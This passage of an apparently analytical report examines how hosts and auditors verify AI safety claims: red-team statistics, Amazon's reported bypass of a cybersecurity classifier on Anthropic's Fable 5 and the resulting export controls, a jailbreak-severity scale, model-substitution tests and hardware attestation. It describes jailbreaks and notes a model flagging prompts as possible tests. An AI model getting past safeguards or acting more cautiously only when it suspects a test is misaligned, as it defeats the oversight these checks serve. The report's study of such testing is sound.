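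OpenAI's board apparently learned of the test by chance. Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

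Earlier reporting supports the claim that a trial took place. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested its Bing chatbot in India in November 2022, and that there were already complaints about it. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing the trial or what it might have learned from users' feedback. The separate allegation that Microsoft bypassed the board depends, in Madhyamam's account, on The New Yorker's interviews and documents.

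If the allegation is right, the intermediary, Microsoft, avoided the check itself. It had access to GPT-4 and controlled Bing, so it could give users the model without the board's approval. Its 2023 statement that GPT-4 had gone through the board's process could be true even if people in India had used the model first. To find out whether they had, an auditor would need to compare the date of the board's approval with the first user requests in the server logs.

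### What a clean result shows

Suppose that a provider tests a model properly and finds nothing wrong. It makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer, and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

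The test would probably have caught a model that failed more than about 1% of the time. But a model that fails 1% of the time would still fail 10,000 times in a million similar requests. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate, so the provider would need about three million clean attempts to show that the model fails less than once in a million.

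Manual testing falls far short of that number. Microsoft's reviewers looked at more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, the successor to its first image generator, and judged a very small number potentially harmful. Even if they had found none in 2,000, the bound would have been 0.15%, or 1,500 harmful pictures in a million.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the provider runs 30 different prompts ten times each, it has 300 answers but has tried only 30 ways of attacking the model. The upper bound on the share of such prompts that can break the model is about 10%. Repeating a prompt is still useful because a model's answers vary. Microsoft noted in 2023 that a prompt may fail to cause harm on one attempt and succeed on another. Attackers can also repeat their prompts, and a jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100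 tries.

Testers must also decide which answers count as failures, and they often use another AI model to do this because there are too many answers to read. Microsoft's researchers have found significant validity gaps in this method and in common red-teaming metrics, which Microsoft says can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. If the judging model misses half of all harmful answers, 300 answers with no detected failures support an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of harmful answers, rather than 1%.

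A larger problem is that the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers choose their own. Microsoft expects people who misuse AI to be persistent and to keep changing their techniques. If one of them discovers a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, they could get harmful answers almost every time from a model that failed less than 1% of the time in testing.

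Test results also go out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warned about audit results. The provider can make its own results outdated by changing a filter or an instruction, and the Phi-4 example shows how much an instruction can matter. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* page shows that the company evaluates new versions of Grok, including that one. For its own frontier models, Microsoft promises a basic assessment of capabilities at least every six months.

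More testing doesn't help if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. As mentioned earlier, Fable 5.2's outputs often included comments that the prompt might be a test. If a model is more cautious in those cases, three million artificial prompts would give a very precise result that overstates how cautious it is in ordinary use. A host may have an advantage here because it handles real requests. Where its contracts and privacy rules allow, it could use those requests to write tests that look more like ordinary work.

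### Harmful content and dangerous capabilities

The tests described so far mostly concern content safety, which is whether a product will give users hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise harmful material. Hosts are well equipped for these tests because they can send thousands of prompts to a model they already run, and a reviewer or classifier can usually recognise a bad answer. They can also add a filter if the results are poor.

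Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a capable person could achieve with the model's help, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The important result is the best one a determined user could get, not the average failure rate, because one working design in 300 attempts may be enough to cause a disaster.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. It might refuse every question about dangerous pathogens but still be able to answer them, and a jailbreak could expose that ability. Another model might write racist jokes on request but be useless to someone building a weapon. Microsoft's published warnings about Grok concern harmful content and jailbreaks, so customers can learn little from them about whether Grok could help someone build a weapon.

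Microsoft has a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities because it trains its own models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Testers first run general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier-level ability, they assess it more deeply and try to bring out its full capabilities, for example by giving it tools or fine-tuning it (training it further for the task). They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

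The framework covers Microsoft's most advanced models. It also covers another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing used to create the original. When Microsoft doesn't know the original amount, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, 100,000 chips would take about 23 hours to perform that many operations. Hosting a model without fine-tuning it does not meet this condition.

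Microsoft could still run the first stage on models it only hosts. It already measures their general performance for its catalogue, as it did with Grok 4. The deeper assessment would be harder to arrange because testers would need the model without its filters and might need the developer's permission to alter the weights. The Deployment Safety Board's work on GPT-4 suggests that a close partner can negotiate such access, but an ordinary reseller may have less influence.

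The assessment also requires specialists. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with eight outside firms and government research institutes that have expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with ten firms that have more general red-teaming experience. A smaller host would probably have to rely on such institutes or on the developer's own results.

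## Reporting a failed safeguard to government: Amazon and Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Amazon was already selling to its cloud customers. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive also told the US government. The government imposed export controls on the model a day later, and Anthropic then switched it off worldwide.

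### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic had considered an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. In April, it gave the model to 12 American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how officials lost trust in Anthropic as it extended access to more organisations, many of them overseas. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

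Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Opus 4.8 answered the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers blocked, as in later versions. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the release.

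Amazon's researchers had documented a bypass by Thursday 11 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

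According to DigitalToday, the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. On Friday 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It applied even inside the United States, because US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it.

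Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to resume using Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) notes that his letter did not restore access to Fable 5.

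The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some reports say the episode lasted 18 days and others say 19, because the controls began on 12 June and lasted 18 days, while Fable's users waited 19 days for the model to return. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

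### The terms of restoration

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model.

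Lutnick said in a letter to Anthropic that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

Anthropic's commitments are more specific. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs, and set aside staff and computing for joint research. It has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In these commitments, Anthropic does not say how often a safeguard may fail before it has to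 withdraw a model.

### Who asked for the test, and how much warning Anthropic had

It is still unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune three days after the shutdown, could not establish the reason or when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Amazon told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* says Amazon did not confirm whether it had spoken to officials about Anthropic.

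The accounts are compatible, since officials could have asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5 and Jassy could still have brought up the bypass on a call about another subject. But what the case shows about cloud providers depends on whether Amazon tested the model unprompted. If it did, a host checked a developer's claim because it saw a reason to. Amazon was acting more like an outside laboratory for the state if the government asked, and other hosts might not run such tests without a similar request.

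The two sides also disagree about how much warning the government gave Anthropic. According to Financial Express, administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

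Twenty-four hours is hard to fit into the known timeline. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night, and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, so officials had less than a day to hear about the bypass, have the NSA review it and negotiate. But even by its own account, Anthropic knew what the government wanted more than four hours before the order. If Amazon told it about the bypass promptly, Anthropic knew about that too, though perhaps not that officials considered it a threat to national security.

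David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led its AI policy, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted Fable back on sale once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

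Anthropic's later repair partly supports Sacks, because it shows that the company could block the reported technique. But training and testing a new classifier took much longer than 90 minutes, so Anthropic could satisfy the government that Friday only by withdrawing the model.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour the president's recent executive order on AI and of releasing Fable 5 even though it knew a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that officials knew about the release and did not object.

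### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific public evidence. The company reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave other models the same problems, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

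Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that software defenders ask every day. By Kahn's account, her description of the bypass did not include Mythos's most dangerous ability, finding several flaws and combining them into an attack without human help. About 100 security professionals, including employees of Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

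These judgments have limits. Anthropic chose Moussouris and ran the comparison itself. The comparison shows that other models could solve the problems in Amazon's report, but not what an attacker could achieve by using the same technique on harder problems. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. If the bypass let Fable 5 find those too, the government would have been right to worry.

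Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new classifier suggests she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the loss of usefulness.

The administration thought the bypass gave users access to Mythos's dangerous capabilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. That comparison is relevant only if the bypass exposed capabilities at that level. Financial Express also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, but does not make clear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their conversations.

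### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Whether Amazon's test refuted Anthropic's safeguard claim depends on how the claim is stated. On release day, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic would block the model from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. A reader who took this to mean that no such request would ever get through would conclude that Amazon had refuted it. Anthropic actually made the weaker claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and said that narrower ones were probably unavoidable.

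Amazon's finding does not refute that claim, because one successful bypass is little evidence of how many other tasks the same technique would unlock. It also does not refute Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

Anthropic and the government were in effect applying different standards. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic's standard has a weakness too, because a jailbreak that isn't universal can still be dangerous. One that worked on only a single program could cause enormous damage if that program ran power stations.

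Anthropic's wording also changed, from describing the results on 12 June as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities to disclosing the exploit demonstration on 30 June. Its later post on Fable's safeguards lists exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities it expects to block. The demonstration seems to belong in that category, even though weaker models could produce it. The safeguard may therefore have failed to work as intended, even if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

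The same post proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic drafted with feedback from partners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop it. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
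- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover the technique

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

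Amazon's finding would presumably also score zero if Anthropic's comparison is right, but it would score much higher if the bypass gave users abilities that only Mythos had. Using the scale in June would therefore have given both sides a question they could test, though it wouldn't have settled the argument. They would still have had to agree on which models and tools to compare against and who would run the tests. Those choices matter because Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently it responds to new jailbreaks.

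### A host without the final say

The government acted on Amazon's finding by issuing an order under export law. The published accounts don't describe Amazon invoking its terms of service or removing Fable 5 from Bedrock before then. If Amazon had removed the model, customers could still have used it through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, but the government's order covered all of these routes.

The order was also much broader than the finding. Amazon had reported a failure in Fable's safeguards, but the government restricted Mythos 5 as well and shut out citizens of allied countries along with those of hostile ones. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the decision was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

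Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order had a very weak legal basis. The powers behind the order were not designed for AI systems that the public uses online, and earlier court decisions have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and did not test these arguments in court before the government lifted the controls.

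Amazon hosted Fable 5, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and developed competing AI models. A long shutdown could have cost Amazon sales and reduced the value of its stake, but it could also have sent customers to Amazon's own models. These interests make Amazon's motives hard to judge, though they don't affect whether the bypass worked. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, and it still listed Fable 5 on Bedrock in October.

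How the report reached the government may also have affected the outcome. Amazon's researchers had produced technical evidence about one bypass, and its chief executive, Jassy, passed on the concern by telephone to Bessent, a cabinet member whose department doesn't run export controls. Jassy told him that he was worried about all frontier models, but the order applied only to Anthropic's. No agreed procedure required anyone to rate the severity of the bypass or hear Anthropic's reply before the government acted.

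### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a week before the release of Fable 5. The order directs agencies to create a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The NSA's director decides, with the help of a classified testing process, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

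The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design this system. In June, officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour the order, even though the review it describes did not yet have to exist. The order also says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence. Yet Lutnick's letter required government permission before any foreign national could use two particular models. One person familiar with the events told Axios that this amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

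The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

Outsiders can't tell how the finished review works. Semafor reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Its columnist argued that there was little to hide yet because the science of testing models was immature. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some tests must stay secret but thinks the government could publish the capabilities that trigger a review. She points out that export rules for encryption long did something similar, with public thresholds and classified assessment methods. She also wants a written explanation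 for any restriction and a way to appeal, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

A review of this kind might not have caught Amazon's bypass. Anthropic says the US government tested Fable's safeguards before release. Amazon reported the problem within days of the public launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review period may be too short to identify some risks and that developers can decline to take part.

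The order doesn't give cloud providers a regular way to report such a failure either. Its pre-release review is between developers and the government. A cloud provider could be one of the trusted partners with early access, as Amazon was for Mythos, but the order doesn't specify what a partner should do if it finds that a safeguard has failed.

The closest thing to a reporting channel is a cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury had to set up within 30 days with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and help distribute fixes. A flaw that a jailbroken model found in a bank's software would clearly fall within its remit, but the order doesn't mention weaknesses in the model's own safeguards.

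Anthropic has promised to participate in the clearinghouse as part of its commitment to share information about jailbreaks, so the members may come to use it for that purpose too. The order would still not require anyone to assess a provider's report, consult the developer or reply by a deadline.

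## Proving which model was tested and which is running

Amazon's bypass was evidence about Anthropic's safeguards only because Amazon had attacked the product that Anthropic made claims about. Customers and regulators can't always be sure that a test and a claim concern the same product. A safety report describes one set of weights with particular filters and settings. The developer may later release a new version, and a host may compress the weights to save memory, add its own instructions, or send some requests to a cheaper model, all under the same name.

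An outsider therefore has to establish that the developer released the model it tested, and that customers are getting answers from that same model. The answers give some evidence. Hardware can give stronger evidence, but only if the company running the model cooperates.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Customers' software usually reaches a model through an API, which accepts requests and returns text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The provider may only want to use less computing power, but anyone who tests the service will be testing the wrong model. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and answer only those with the advertised model.

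Simply looking for unusual answers doesn't work well, because honest hosts run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the choice of words is), penalise repeated words, or add hidden instructions called system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that tries to separate these differences from substitution. The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

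1. The auditor sends the service 200 prompts, for example, and uses its own copy to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. An answer's score is *z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation, so a typical answer scores about 0.
2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers together.
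3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. To set the limit, it runs its own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and records how many such answers each one produces.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They had classed these services as honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. To simulate cheating, the researchers replaced about 10% of the advertised model's answers (roughly 20 in 200) with another model's. The test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, and the median detection rate was 99%.

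In one combination, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The test never detected this older model when it gave 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests, and caught it in only 7% of cases when it gave a quarter of them. This is a serious safety gap, because an older release can write much like its successor but have weaker safeguards.

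The 6.9% figure also leaves out ten services that used heavily compressed weights, documented adding their own system prompts, or ignored the requested temperature. And the test is designed to tolerate some changes that matter for safety. An auditor using *API-TAIL* would try to treat an added instruction as an honest difference in settings, even if it had as much effect as the instruction Microsoft gave Phi-4.

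The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). A model hub or cloud marketplace could afford to run it regularly on open models. Only Anthropic and hosts that can run Claude's weights could test Claude this way.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation identifies a model by a hash of its weights, so nobody has to guess from its answers which model it is. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of the weights it tested without revealing the weights.

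1. The chip vendor builds a secret key into each chip, in a form that nobody should be able to extract, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and the main software as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The software loads the model and hashes the weights.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the hash of the weights and a random number supplied by the verifier. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.
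5. The verifier checks the signature against the vendor's certificate, the measurements against those of approved software, and the hash of the weights against the one in the safety report.

In this process the hardware measures only the software, and the software measures the weights. A rigged program could therefore insert any hash, so the verifier has to know what the program does. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by publishing the software and its build scripts, so that anyone can inspect the code, rebuild it and confirm that it gives the same measurement.

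Reports also need to cover filters and system prompts. If a developer's filters run on a separate machine, the host could switch them off without changing the report on the model, so that machine needs its own report. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request and an older Claude model replies, the report would have to identify the model that answered.

A hash can also be too strict. If a host compresses the weights by storing each number less precisely, the hash changes even if the model's answers barely change. Schnabl and colleagues propose compressing the model on the protected machine, which then signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

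### Testing without revealing the weights or the questions

In an ordinary outside evaluation, either the developer has to give the auditor the model's weights, or the auditor has to show the developer the test questions, which the developer could then use to train its next model. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a procedure that avoids both and doesn't require either side to trust the cloud provider.

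The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and questions. The cloud provider's machine then starts an enclave, a protected area with encrypted memory. The enclave generates a new encryption key and an attestation showing which software created the key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.

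The software in the enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. It also produces a signed statement that links this score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. The cloud provider can read the score but handles the weights and questions only in encrypted form.

Customers can use the log later. The model they use runs in another enclave, where the software stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the tested version's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score. A customer who gets a harmful answer can give this statement to a regulator as evidence.

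The researchers built a working version on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with two ordinary set-ups.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam questions correct | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
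| Enclave on ordinary processors, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Same number of processor cores without an enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors without an enclave because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as small as five times on GPUs with confidential computing.

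Even the slow version is affordable for a small model. Collecting 300 answers of 400 tokens each would take about 18 hours and cost $7 in the enclave, compared with ten minutes and 14 cents on the GPU. Frontier models are much larger and need many GPUs working together. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 did not yet support multi-GPU setups. Their prototype shows that the procedure works, but not that an auditor could use it on a model like Fable 5.2.

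The procedure suits questions the auditor can write in advance. Red-teamers and biologists need to read the model's answers to decide what to try next, but the enclave releases only a score. The developer could agree to let them see the answers, but the auditor would then learn more about the model than this design allows.

### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that particular software ran on particular weights and, for an evaluation, produced a particular score. It could expose a developer that tested one version and sold another, or a host that compressed a model without telling anyone. It also makes outdated results easy to spot, because any change to the weights changes their hash.

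The proof does not cover the quality of the test. If Anthropic had run its doubtful DNA-design test in an enclave, the signed score would have had the same flaws. As with any test, the score is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to other prompts.

An attestation also does not rule out other running copies. A developer could keep one attested copy for auditors and another, with its safeguards off, for internal use. Customers who demand a signed statement with every answer know which model they are using, but not what the developer serves to anyone else. A regulator looking for hidden copies would need other evidence, such as records of chips and computing use.

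### Attacks on the hardware and trust in its maker

The company that houses a protected machine has the best opportunity to attack it. Attackers can infer secrets from small differences in timing or power use, interfere with the processor while it runs, or make it confuse one part of its memory with another. Schnabl and colleagues cite published research on several such attacks. A successful attack might expose the model's weights. If it exposed the signing key, the attacker could forge reports that pass every check.

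Because the report identifies the software version, verifiers can reject versions with known flaws. That won't help against a flaw nobody has found yet, and a flaw in the chip itself may be hard to repair. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system does, but need not prevent it. This may be enough to deter a commercial developer, which could lose customers and face lawsuits if someone discovered the tampering. A government determined to hide a military project might take the risk.

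Attestation also moves trust from the host to the chip vendor. The verifier has to trust that the vendor designed the chip properly, kept its signing keys safe and did not certify false reports. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon supplied both the cloud service and the protected hardware, so users still had to trust Amazon. If Anthropic used the same system for Claude, the checks would depend on Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

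Running the evaluation on hardware from several vendors would make the result harder to forge, because verifiers could choose which vendor's attestation to trust. But the developer would have to send its weights to every machine, and a successful attack on any one could leak the weights. Mathematical proofs that a computation was correct don't require trust in a chip vendor, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

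### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that support attestation, and its Fleet Intelligence service uses attestation to check the chips themselves. A small open-source program, which customers install on their servers, sends readings such as power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The service is free to owners and users of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

Once a day, or on request, the program also collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration and signs them with a key in the chip. Another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

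Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Business Standard, which carried Nvidia's first description of the method in December 2025. An Nvidia official said the method would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, and the company said it could indicate which country a chip was in.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general technique for checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its signed identity, so another machine can't answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000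 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. A slow reply is inconclusive, because a congested network can also cause the delay.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that neoclouds will use the tool to show which chips they have, and where, in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers only some overseas neoclouds.

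Nvidia had already started to pressure cloud providers in Southeast Asia, a common smuggling route to China. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers there had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. The article added that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

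Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which is only as many as the single training cluster in the earlier calculations. The company gave no start date for the new requirement and did not say how audits would establish location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It has also not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

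The software can't locate a chip that nobody has switched on. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December that data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. Huang also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling, after getting the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at all the boxes. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could help find chips that never appear in the software.

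Fleet Intelligence can establish that a genuine GPU is probably in Malaysia, but this doesn't verify a safety claim, because it doesn't show who is renting the GPU, which model it is running or whether anyone has tested that model. The attestation covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, which is only the first step in an attested evaluation. Someone would still have to measure the software that runs the model and hash the weights.

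### Mechanisms that exist and mechanisms that don't

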